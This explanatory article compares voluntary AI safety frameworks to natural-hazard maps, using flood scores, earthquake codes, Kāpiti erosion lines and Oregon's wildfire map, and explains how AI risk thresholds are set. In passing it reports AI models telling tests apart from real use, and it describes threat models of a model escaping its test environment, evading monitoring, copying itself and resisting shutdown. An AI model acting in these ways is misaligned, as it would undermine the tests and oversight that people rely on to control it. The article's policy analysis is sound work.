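# Non-binding risk maps and voluntary risk classification of frontier AI systems

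## What a risk map is and what makes it non-binding

A risk map is a published classification that assigns places or systems to levels of hazard or risk. On a flood map, for example, colours show how often the river is likely to reach each street, and on an earthquake map, shading shows how hard the ground may shake. Since 2023, several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have published comparable documents for their own products, known as safety frameworks, which sort AI models into classes of danger and set out precautions for each class. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such classifications are non-binding, meaning that they carry no legal duty or penalty of their own.

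Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, with no set threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Under that definition, the boundary also shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment.

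Some laws already apply to frontier AI, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI. As of late 2026, however, there appears to be no general licensing regime that would require developers to get permission before releasing a model of a given class. It is an open question whether voluntary classes can serve the same purpose in the meantime.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

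If a river floods a low-lying street about once in a hundred years, the flood is the hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The houses and the people in them are the exposure, which is whatever the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the water would harm them, which depends on things like whether the ground floor is above the water line. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, given the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, uses much the same scheme but defines disaster risk as the likelihood of death, injury or damage within a given number of years.

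*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) carries the scheme over to AI as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only indicates that the terms interact. An archived American guidance page, *your earthquake risk*, joins the same three terms with plus signs. Multiplication is the better shorthand because an empty floodplain poses no risk to residents however often it floods, whereas adding the terms would give it a risk above zero.

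Suppose forty houses worth £300,000 each stand on the street, and the hundred-year flood would destroy 30% of their value. The expected loss is 0.01 × £12 million × 0.3, or £36,000 a year. If the owners raise the houses so that the same flood destroys only 5% of their value, the expected loss falls to £6,000 a year, even though the flood hazard hasn't changed.

Now take an AI model that can find flaws in the software that runs web servers, including flaws that nobody has yet reported. That ability is the hazard. The exposure is every server running the software that someone using the model could reach over the internet. Vulnerability is how badly an attack would go for those servers, and much of it comes down to patching: an operator who installs fixes within a day will usually lose less than one who takes a year. (Security engineers call the flaw itself a vulnerability. Disaster researchers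 mean susceptibility to damage, and theirs is the sense that a risk map needs.)

Different people control the three terms. The developer can restrict the model, a network administrator can take servers off the public internet, and the software's maintainers can ship patches. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also gives a longer version of the equation that divides by the ability to cope, which for a server operator might mean good backups. The measures outside the developer's control reduce risk without making the model less capable.

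Sources define "hazard" differently. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, proposes to call an event an "AI hazard" when the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful, and an "AI incident" when actual harm results. A hazard in this sense is an event, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the safety-engineering sense, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and can exist for years without anything happening.

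"Risk" also has two meanings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the second definition for frontier AI, which seems right, because under the first a company could rate the danger to its own plans and still call the result a risk class.

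### Why most AI classifications are closer to hazard maps

*The EarthWord*, a series in which the United States Geological Survey explains its terms, describes two towns beside the same earthquake fault. They face the same hazard but different risks, because only one has buildings that can withstand shaking. A risk map would have to distinguish the towns, even though a hazard map would shade them alike.

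European Union flood law distinguishes hazard maps from risk maps and has required member states to draw both. A hazard map shows how far the water would spread and how deep it would be in floods of differing probability. A risk map shows roughly how many people live in the area that would flood, what kind of economic activity takes place there, and which industrial sites might leak pollution. Mapmakers have to collect this information separately, because studying the river does not provide it.

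In most AI classifications, developers assign a class largely on the results of capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, finds that most risk management for advanced AI has relied on such tests because they are relatively simple to carry out and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. In the server example, a capability test measures how well the model finds flaws, but not how many servers are within reach or how fast their owners patch them.

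The match with a hazard map is not exact. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, which is closer to a risk map. In other cases it is hard to tell which kind of map is being used. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for often failing to specify whether a threshold concerns the model's raw capability alone or also its context, including whether the user is a novice or an expert. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set out what the developer must do as capability rises, but little about who downstream may obtain that capability.

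Engineers make good use of hazard maps, but these maps are misleading when read as risk maps. A model in a high class that only a few vetted testers can use may well cause less harm than a model one class lower with millions of users, in which case ranking the two by class alone would put them in the wrong order.

Some researchers want to move from mapping hazard to mapping risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for the conditions under which a developer releases a model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk on that basis, though important quantitative uncertainties remain, and notes that data on biological risk are scarcer. Caputo and colleagues also prefer numbers where they are available, but warn that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large. A full risk map of frontier AI is therefore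 still mostly a proposal, and for now people only know how to draw the hazard map.

### What non-binding means

A risk map with no legal force of its own can still have many consequences if others attach them to it.

An earthquake hazard map contains estimates, such as the peak ground acceleration that shaking has a 5% chance of exceeding in 50 years, and these bind no one by themselves. The archived USGS page *Earthquake Hazards 101* lists uses of the American maps, including building codes, highway bridge design, insurance rates and construction standards for waste-disposal sites. Where a legally binding building code has adopted the map, an engineer has to design to it, but a family thinking of buying a house nearby can look up the same figure and do as it pleases. USGS's *What is seismic hazard?* also distinguishes technical users, who probably have to follow predefined rules, from private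 readers, who can choose a probability level based on how anxious they are to avoid shaking.

Others can attach consequences to an AI risk class in the same way. A developer does so when its safety framework contains an if-then commitment, a promise to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain class. This is a weak obligation because the developer can usually rewrite it. Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether the developer kept its promise; Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks have no standardised external audits.

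An insurer could charge more to cover a model in a high risk class, or refuse to cover it. The developer would then be bound by the insurance contract, though not by the class itself. After an accident, a court could treat a published class as evidence of what the developer knew and how much care was reasonable. A licensing body could go furthest by making permission depend on a model's class, which would make the class binding in practice, regardless of who drew it up.

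A law can require someone to publish a risk map without giving the map's classes any legal force. EU member states must prepare flood maps, but that duty doesn't determine whether anyone may build in the mapped areas. California's SB 53 is somewhat similar, since it sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. A non-binding document can also support compliance with a binding law. Companies sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily, but its purpose is to help them comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

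### Who issues the classes

Developers are the most prominent issuers of non-binding risk maps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two main classes, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels an important political question, one left to the companies for now because regulators have not stepped in. This is an obvious weakness, because the companies are classifying the risks of products they sell.

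Outside evaluators can correct for some of that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is an example, although it assesses the quality of developers' policies, and a developer with a good policy can still have a dangerous model. Insurers also classify risks when they sort what they cover into bands with different rates, as they do for earthquakes using hazard maps.

Standards bodies mostly supply methods that others use for classification. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards largely predate frontier systems and primarily address narrow systems. Governments can also issue guidance without legislating. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, gives structured advice on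 categorising and countering AI risks, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the non-binding initiatives.

### Five tests of a useful interim classification

A voluntary classification that has to serve until legislation arrives should meet five tests.

1. It tracks real danger. Models in higher classes should be the ones that would do more harm if nobody took precautions. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo and colleagues observe, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The baseline matters too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that if developers compare each new model only with earlier models, they may come to accept by small steps a danger they would have rejected outright.

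2. Two assessors would agree on the class. If one assumes a novice attacker and the other an expert, they can examine the same model and place it differently, and both will have followed the rules. Agreement is no guarantee of truth, of course, since two assessors can share a bad test.

3. A class changes what someone does. Caputo and colleagues want specific mitigations for every tier. Existing frameworks vary a good deal here: the lowest classes at the chipmaker NVIDIA require engineers to document the evaluation results, while the highest class at the South Korean company Naver means that the system stays undeployed.

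4. Its issuer revises it when it goes out of date. A model's class can lapse because the model has gained new tools, or because the world around it has changed. Caputo and colleagues would have developers classify repeatedly, from before the main training run until after release.

5. Law can replace it. A legislature or regulator should be able to take over the classes, or at least the measurements beneath them, without starting again. That is difficult while different organisations take what Caputo and colleagues call "divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches".

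Some of these tests can conflict. Estimates of expected harm do better on the first, because they account for users, exposed systems and the state of those systems' defences. A score on a fixed set of tasks does better on the second, because two laboratories can reproduce it, but it leaves out most of those factors. The fourth and fifth tests can also conflict. An issuer that redraws its classes every few months may keep them accurate, but very little will stay the same long enough for a legislature to copy it.

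## How natural hazard maps are made, and what they did without legal force

US government scientists have been revising the national earthquake map since 1948, and building code committees have copied it, sometimes decades late. This makes it a good case for studying what happens when the issuer of a non-binding classification keeps revising it. Maps of coastal erosion, wildfire and floods have shorter histories and have drawn more anger. Much of that anger was about numbers that property owners could not check, so it helps to know how mapmakers calculate them.

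### Calculating an earthquake map

To make a probabilistic earthquake map, the mapmaker first lists every source of earthquakes that could shake the mapped area. A source may be a known fault or a wider area where earthquakes happen without an obvious fault.

The next step is to estimate how often each source produces an earthquake of each magnitude. The first American map of this type, in 1976, relied mostly on the record of past earthquakes. That record is short, but in many regions earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so seismologists can use the frequent small ones to estimate the rate of large ones not yet recorded. Their estimate for a source can still be wrong. *USGS Spectral Response Maps and Their Relationship with Seismic Design Forces* (Leyendecker, Perkins and colleagues, 1995) explains that the authors' 1994 maps allowed for a greater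 likelihood of large earthquakes on the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific Northwest.

The mapmaker then models how hard each earthquake would shake the site. Shaking fades with distance, but two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a place quite differently, so the model gives a range of values. Finally, the mapmaker multiplies each earthquake's yearly rate by the chance that it would shake the site harder than a chosen level, and adds up the results. According to USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*, the sum covers all possible magnitudes and distances.

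Here is the sum for an invented site with only three possible earthquakes. The chosen level is 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity.

| Earthquake | Times per year | Chance of exceeding 0.2 g at the site | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6, 20 km away | 0.010 | 10% | 0.0010 |
| Magnitude 7, 20 km away | 0.001 | 60% | 0.0006 |
| Magnitude 7, 60 km away | 0.005 | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Total | | | 0.0021 |

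The site shakes harder than 0.2 g about 0.0021 times a year, or once in 476 years on average. Engineers call this average gap the return period. The smallest earthquake in the table contributes most to this rate, because it is close and happens fairly often.

A family deciding where to live will care more about the next few decades. The chance P that the shaking exceeds the chosen level at least once in t years, given a return period of T years, is:

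P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

This assumes that earthquakes occur independently and at a steady average rate, so the chance of no earthquake in t years is exp(−t/T). For the invented site, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − exp(−0.105), or about 10%. The steady rate is a poor assumption where industry causes the earthquakes, for example by pumping waste water underground.

Mapmakers usually work in the other direction. They fix the chance at 10% in 50 years and solve for the return period:

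T = −50 / ln(0.9) ≈ 475 years

They then find the level of shaking that each site exceeds once in that time on average, and print it on the map. The invented site would get about 0.2 g. USGS points out that the probability is the same everywhere and only the shaking varies, so the results aren't really probability maps. A map could instead fix the shaking at 0.20 g and show the chance of exceeding it.

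A return period is an average interval, though it is easy to misread as a timetable. Shaking with a 475-year return period may come twice in a century or not at all in a thousand years, and it has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once in any 475 years. Similarly, a house on the edge of the hundred-year floodplain has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which sounds more alarming than "once in a hundred years".

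### Earthquake zones in American building codes

Franklin Ulrich of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey drew the first national map in 1948, without any of this mathematics. Its four zones, numbered 0 to 3, stood for no, minor, moderate and major damage. *A probabilistic estimate of maximum acceleration in rock*, the paper behind the 1976 map, notes that Ulrich did not define the zones further or suggest how often the damage would occur. A town that could expect a disaster every century might therefore share a zone with one that could expect a disaster every five thousand years.

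The map was crude, but it soon appeared in building rules. Olshansky (1998) records in *Promoting the Adoption and Enforcement of Seismic Building Codes*, a guidebook for state officials, that the 1949 edition of the Uniform Building Code contained the first national seismic hazard map. This was almost certainly Ulrich's, since there was no other. The code was a model published by a private organisation, and it bound builders only where a state or local government adopted it. This approach was already familiar, because the fire insurers' national board had published a model building law in 1905.

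Over about forty years, a map without legal force helped to start a large body of law. By 1960, more than 60% of American municipalities had adopted a building code, although several model codes were in use and local governments sometimes treated the earthquake sections as optional. In 1990 an executive order required federal agencies to use earthquake-resistant design in new buildings.

There is some evidence that the codes saved buildings. Olshansky reports that most of the building damage in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area was to unreinforced masonry that predated seismic codes. This is what one would expect if the codes worked, but the damaged buildings were also older and made of a weaker material, so the codes may not explain all of the difference.

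But the code committees were slow to follow the science. Government scientists issued their last map with numbered zones in 1969 and their first probabilistic map in 1976, with new versions in 1982, 1988 and 1990. Leyendecker and colleagues report that every seismic map in the main American codes of the mid-1990s was still derived from the 1976 one. The 1997 Uniform Building Code still used numbered zones, 28 years after the scientists last issued a map with them, according to *Discussion of Zone Maps*, an archived USGS page.

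The committees also changed the numbers. On the 1976 map, the strongest shaking near California's San Andreas fault reached 80% of gravity. In the 1988 Uniform Building Code, the highest zone had a factor of 0.4, which Structure magazine equates with an effective peak ground acceleration of 40% of gravity. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and USGS concedes that "effective peak acceleration" has no clear physical definition. But Leyendecker and colleagues write that engineers truncated high western values, among other changes, when they turned the scientific map into the code map. They explain that scientists review the USGS maps, whereas a code map must be approved through a consensus process and may end up quite different.

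Canada linked its hazard maps more closely to its building code. Government of Canada's *National Seismic Hazard Maps* describes how the Geological Survey of Canada assesses earthquake hazard for the national building code, which has a new edition every five years. This schedule gives the scientists a regular chance to correct the previous edition. The 1970 edition included a calculated map of the whole country, while earlier editions had only a sketch of some regions.

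### Erosion lines on the Kāpiti coast

In Kāpiti, a coastal district of New Zealand, hazard lines lasted only a few years. In 2008 the council received a study of coastal erosion that it had commissioned from Roger Shand, with projections for the next 50 years. According to a report by Kāpiti Coast District Council, the council then put a notice of the study on every new Land Information Memorandum for a coastal property. People can request a memorandum before they buy, to see what the council knows about the land.

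The council later showed the hazard on these documents as lines on a map. It also proposed a district plan with erosion zones based on where the shoreline might be in 50 and 100 years. Buddle Findlay, the law firm that acted for the council, says the plan restricted building and subdivision in the zones and affected thousands of properties. The lines on the property documents imposed no restrictions, although a buyer could offer less for a house because of them.

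Two residents, Mike and Veronica Weir, asked the High Court to review the property documents. In 2013, Judge Joe Williams held that the law required the council to disclose what it knew about the hazard. But he called the lines a "starkly simplistic" summary of Shand's complex findings and thought they could seriously damage the value of coastal property. In *Judge rules on Weir judicial review*, Kāpiti Coast District Council welcomed the decision and said it had already removed the lines from the documents the previous week. It reworded the notices to reflect the scientific debate and referred buyers to its website for the lines.

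The council also withdrew the provisions for the zones in its plan, as its own lawyers confirm. Coastal Ratepayers United, a residents' group with an interest in the dispute, says in a 2019 release on Scoop that an expert panel appointed at the group's request advised against using the lines in the plan. In 2017 the High Court dismissed an appeal by the group over the coastal rules in the older 1999 plan. Kāpiti Coast District Council's *Council welcomes High Court decision* (2017) shows that the council still had to develop new hazard provisions then, nine years after it received Shand's study.

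The lines seem to have failed because they left out the uncertainty. A projection of a shoreline 50 years ahead has a wide margin of error, which a single line on a map doesn't show, and the line can put one house in the hazard area and the house next door outside it. The judge accepted that buyers should have the information but objected to presenting it as a line.

### Oregon's wildfire map

Oregon's map is a less clear example of a non-binding map, because it came with duties. Under Senate Bill 762, the state classed each lot as low, moderate or high hazard. Bend Source lists the map's purposes as educating residents, deciding where to spend money on prevention, and identifying where rules on fire-resistant building and clearing vegetation might one day apply. But OPB's *Oregon Legislature repeals contested wildfire hazard map* (2025) describes the rules as already applying to homeowners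 in some high-risk areas. It is therefore unclear how much the map had required anyone to do before the legislature repealed it.

Rural owners objected that the state claimed to know the risk to each property without having inspected it. The Bend Bulletin's *Oregon lawmakers repeal controversial wildfire hazard map* reports that they also blamed the map for rising insurance costs. The first objection had merit, and the Oregon Senate Majority Office's *Broad-based Collaboration Will Replace Flawed Wildfire Maps to Protect Oregon Communities* (2025), from the Democrats who led the repeal, accepts that the map did not correctly represent differences between individual properties. It is harder to tell whether the map raised insurance costs, because insurers can buy or build their own wildfire models and might have raised their prices anyway.

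Oregon's senate voted unanimously in April 2025 to repeal the state's wildfire hazard map, the house followed in June by 50 votes to 1, and the governor signed the bill. According to *Oregon Repeals Statewide Wildfire Hazard Map and Mitigation Requirements* (Nesteroff, 2025), the repeal also removed the building standards, the rules on clearing space around houses, and the map's use in sellers' disclosures. State agencies are to write model standards for clearing instead, and local governments may choose to adopt building codes. Precautions in Oregon are therefore more voluntary than before, and the state no longer has the map that showed where they were most needed.

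California states that its wildfire maps guide planning, not insurance. That may be why the state draws them, but the issuer of a public map has little control over who else uses it. The seismic zone map in the Uniform Building Code was meant for designing buildings. Yet according to Bureau Veritas' *Update to Seismic Mapping Causes Tremors in Industry*, most lenders and rating agencies required a seismic study for any property in zones 3 and 4, because the map was the easiest non-technical guide available. Bureau Veritas provides services to the property industry and so has an interest in the subject, but its account is plausible, since a map with only five numbers helps a lender sort thousands of buildings quickly.

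### Flood scores on property websites

The best evidence on what a hazard class does without legal force comes from a randomised experiment at Redfin, an American property website and brokerage, reported in *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024). Redfin enrolled about 17.5 million users between 1 October 2020 and 3 January 2021 and showed a random half of them a flood score for each home, along with the chance of a flood over periods of up to 30 years. The scores came from the climate risk modeller First Street and ran from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme).

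Nobody had to read the scores or act on them, and Redfin did little to draw attention to them. They appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page, users could not filter their searches by them, and sellers did not know about them.

The main analysis covers the 1.3 million registered users, whom the researchers could follow reliably. The flood risk scores made no detectable difference to most users' browsing, and there was no change on average. But users who had been looking at homes with severe or extreme flood risk went on to view homes with scores 4.7% lower than those viewed by similar users in the control group. By the ninth week the gap was nearly 12%.

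Their offers changed much more. Users in this group made offers on homes with scores about 57% lower than those the control group chose, and bought homes with scores about 59% lower. (Redfin itself reports 54% for offers.) People apparently kept looking at risky houses but became reluctant to bid on them. They were no less likely to make an offer on some house, so the information led them to choose different homes rather than give up on buying.

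The estimate for offers has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true reduction could be much smaller than 57%. Fairweather worked for Redfin, another author had also worked there, and the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Random assignment still strengthens the study, because it rules out the explanation that cautious buyers sought out the scores.

The experiment also affected prices, at least for some homes. By chance, some listings had more viewers with access to the scores than others did, and the researchers used this variation to estimate the effect on the final price. They found no significant effect across all listings, but they did find one for high-risk homes outside the risk zones on the official flood maps of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). If every Redfin viewer of such a home had the score, the sale price relative to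 the asking price would be about $5,300 lower than if none had it, or 1.3% of the price. Inside FEMA's zones there was no significant change, probably because buyers there already knew about the risk, so hazard maps seem to influence people mainly when the information is new to them.

Fairweather and colleagues also estimate that high-risk homes would lose about $85,000, or 21% of their price, if every buyer in the market had the scores. This estimate is much less reliable, because at most about 8% of the market could have had the scores during the experiment, and the calculation assumes that the effect grows in strict proportion to the share of the market that has them.

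*The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026) compares homes on either side of the boundary between the "severe" and "extreme" labels after property sites published the scores nationwide. Homes with the "extreme" label sold for 3.3% less and stayed on the market a week longer. This is the effect of crossing one boundary, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21%, but it shows that the label itself matters. Two houses with nearly the same flood risk can sell for different prices because a modeller put the cutoff between them. An AI developer whose model falls just short of a higher class would have a similar reason to care where the boundary lies.

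Billings and colleagues also find that the buyers of "extreme" homes had incomes 5.3% lower, and they attribute the shift mainly to the fall in price. The disclosure helped buyers who could afford to avoid the flood risk, but it moved some of that risk onto poorer households, and the number of houses exposed to flooding stayed the same.

Zillow, a larger rival of Redfin, stopped showing First Street's scores in November 2025. *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025) reports that the decision followed complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a database of homes for sale that Zillow relies on. Real Estate News (2025) considers the listing service's role less clear. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some owners had found that they could not challenge them.

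Art Carter, the listing service's chief executive, also objected to the flood estimates themselves. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings* quotes him as saying that the service had seen whole neighbourhoods given a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years, including some in areas that had not flooded for 40 to 50 years. If the yearly chance had always been 50%, the chance of forty dry years in a row would be about one in a trillion. Either the hazard had risen enormously, the model was badly wrong about those places, or First Street was counting events as floods that the residents did not.

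First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, replied that the company's data had proved highly accurate in the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025, according to USC Dornsife. That supports its fire model, but the complaint was about floods. A fair test would compare the flood scores with actual floods in each neighbourhood, with all the results published, including the misses.

Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com continued to show the scores after Zillow removed them. In April 2026, the Office of Rep. Casten (2026) published a letter to the listing services' national council that cited the removal.

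### What made the maps influential, and what brought them down

All these maps got their influence from money that somebody other than the mapmaker controlled, and the same money created their opponents. A map that costs nobody money will have few opponents, but it will probably not change much either. During the Redfin experiment, no seller or agent complained about the flood scores, because sellers did not know about them. Once the scores were public, Online Marketplaces reports, a seller in Virginia saw a buyer cancel a visit because of one.

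Publishing the method helped less than one might hope. First Street's flood model had been peer reviewed, and Fairweather and colleagues describe it as open source. Other modellers can therefore look for errors, but this does little to show an owner why her own house scores a nine. Rural owners in Oregon had a similar concern when they complained that nobody had visited their land. A method can be sound across a whole state and still be wrong about a particular lot, and owners mostly care about their own lot. Publishing the margin of error would also help. First Street's scores appeared without confidence intervals, and Kāpiti's lines had a similar fault.

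Unlike the flood scores, the earthquake maps had a regular forum where people could dispute them. Olshansky describes how the model code organisations let anyone propose an amendment and speak at a hearing, after which government members voted. The codes came out every three years, so those who lost could try again. Owners who objected to a Zillow score had no such forum and could only try to get rid of the score altogether. The objectors in Kāpiti and Oregon succeeded with the help of a court and a legislature, both of which can throw out a map far more easily than they can correct the rating of one house.

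Objections can also weaken hazard maps or delay their use. The code committees lowered the highest earthquake values and kept using old maps for decades. Fairweather and colleagues say FEMA's flood maps understate the danger because the maps need the agreement of local politicians and businesses. First Street's model puts about 1.7 times as many properties at a 1% yearly risk of flooding as FEMA's maps do. Some of that difference comes from rainfall and small streams that FEMA's maps leave out, so local lobbying can't explain all of it.

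A reasonable compromise would be to let the people affected challenge facts about their own property, such as the height of the ground floor, but leave the method and the cutoffs to people with no financial stake in the result. This is harder to arrange for frontier AI, because a developer that classifies its own model can resolve its objections privately before anyone outside the company sees the classification.

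## How the classes and thresholds are drawn

An AI developer has to choose which harms to assess, because a general-purpose model could contribute to very many, whereas an earthquake mapmaker knows from the start which danger to map. The developer then has to describe how a model could lead to each chosen harm, decide what to measure, set the cut-offs between classes, and attach precautions to each class.

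OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates these steps well because it gives reasons for many of its choices. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest edition, although a successor is on the way. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite. OpenAI was still using the old classes in November, when it rated a new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, though it may not list every document.

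### From a harm to a precaution

OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a capability closely only if tests can measure the capability and it could plausibly lead to harm on this scale. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

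Three capabilities meet these criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts several others in "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical class. These include help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

Requiring that tests can measure a capability is practical, but it could leave a serious danger off the map only because nobody has built a good test for it. Requiring that harm be immediate or irremediable tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly. Damage to the information environment, which Caputo and colleagues give as an example of a significant risk that seems inherently hard to quantify, would probably fail both requirements.

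The next step is to write a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to the harm. For cyberattacks, OpenAI reasons that bottlenecks limit how many attacks criminals can carry out today, so a model that removed them could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The framework also describes how a model that could break out of its test environment or evade monitoring might stop OpenAI from tracking any of the other risks.

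The threat model suggests where to set the thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. Until the company specifies which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, the framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model.

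### Four bases for a cut-off

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the easiest basis to measure. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

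A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but the result is a poor indicator of danger. Two models can use the same compute even if one is trained mostly on novels and the other on computer code. Better algorithms can also give a later model the same abilities with less compute. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

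Capability is a better proxy for risk, but measuring it requires a test that can stand in for the dangerous act, and usually a baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. A 2026 baseline would include the help people already get from other AI models, so the same model could cross the 2021 threshold but not the 2026 one.

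Capability tests can also miss dangers because models have what Caputo and colleagues call "jagged" profiles, meaning they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that look equally hard. A model might be bad at writing attack code but very good at persuading employees to hand over their passwords. A developer that tests only for attack code will put that model in too low a class.

Estimated risk is the most direct basis for a threshold. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, and other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

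To use this basis for AI, a developer needs to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would fail, how much the model would help them, and how much damage would follow. The result can look much more reliable than the guesses it is calculated from.

Scenarios are useful for harms that nobody can quantify. In the approach Caputo and colleagues describe, experts choose representative scenarios of how harm could occur. The top tier is for a scenario that could happen in full, and lower tiers are for partial versions. For example, in a scenario about an attack on a hospital, a model that could only break into the network would go in a lower tier than one that could also spread through it and shut down the equipment.

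This approach needs people who know how attackers and hospitals work. It gives misleading results when real events follow a path that nobody wrote down. Caputo and colleagues accept that mapping every harmful scenario for a general-purpose system would be difficult or impossible. They want the set of scenarios to include safeguard failures and interactions between systems, which a test of one model would probably miss.

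### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But they warn that a company that sets these thresholds without first deciding how much risk is too much cannot know whether they keep risk acceptable. They propose that the company set a limit on risk, model how capabilities could lead to harm, find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in this indirect way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

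A made-up case shows how this could work. Suppose a developer decides that its model may cause no more than one extra billion-dollar cyberattack per century, or 0.01 a year. Criminals make 20 serious attempts at such an attack each year, and one attempt in ten gets useful help from the model despite the safeguards. If u is the amount by which this help raises an attempt's chance of success, then:

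20 × 0.1 × u ≤ 0.01

So u can be at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. The capability threshold should be the test result that corresponds to that much help. If better safeguards limited help to one attempt in a hundred, the limit on u would rise to 5 percentage points, and the developer could safely release a more capable model.

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers well enough. If criminals make 200 attempts a year, the threshold falls to 0.05 percentage points, and if they make two, it rises to 5 points. A wrong guess about the number of attempts could therefore put the threshold off by a factor of ten in either direction. Half a percentage point is also hard to detect. If a tenth of attempts succeed without the model, a controlled trial would need more than 50,000 attempts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

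Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and they add that a firm limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

They still see advantages in setting a limit on risk. A company that has named its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once it has a valuable model, that whatever risk the model poses must be acceptable. It can also focus its safety effort where it would reduce risk the most, and it is less likely to commit too early to particular safeguards.

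On balance, they seem right about the order of the work. To do the calculation above, the developer has to write down its guess about the number of attempts, which a police force or security company with better information can then correct. Nobody should trust the resulting threshold, but a developer that sets a capability threshold directly relies on similar guesses without stating them.

Even with better estimates, somebody has to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk, how much companies should spend on reducing it, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits, but they encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

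### The Oxford proposal for common tiers

In their Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues prefer to use expected harm. They would use scenarios if numbers are unavailable, and capability alone only if scenarios don't work either. Koessler and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse for now, although both groups expect risk estimates to play a larger role as the estimates improve.

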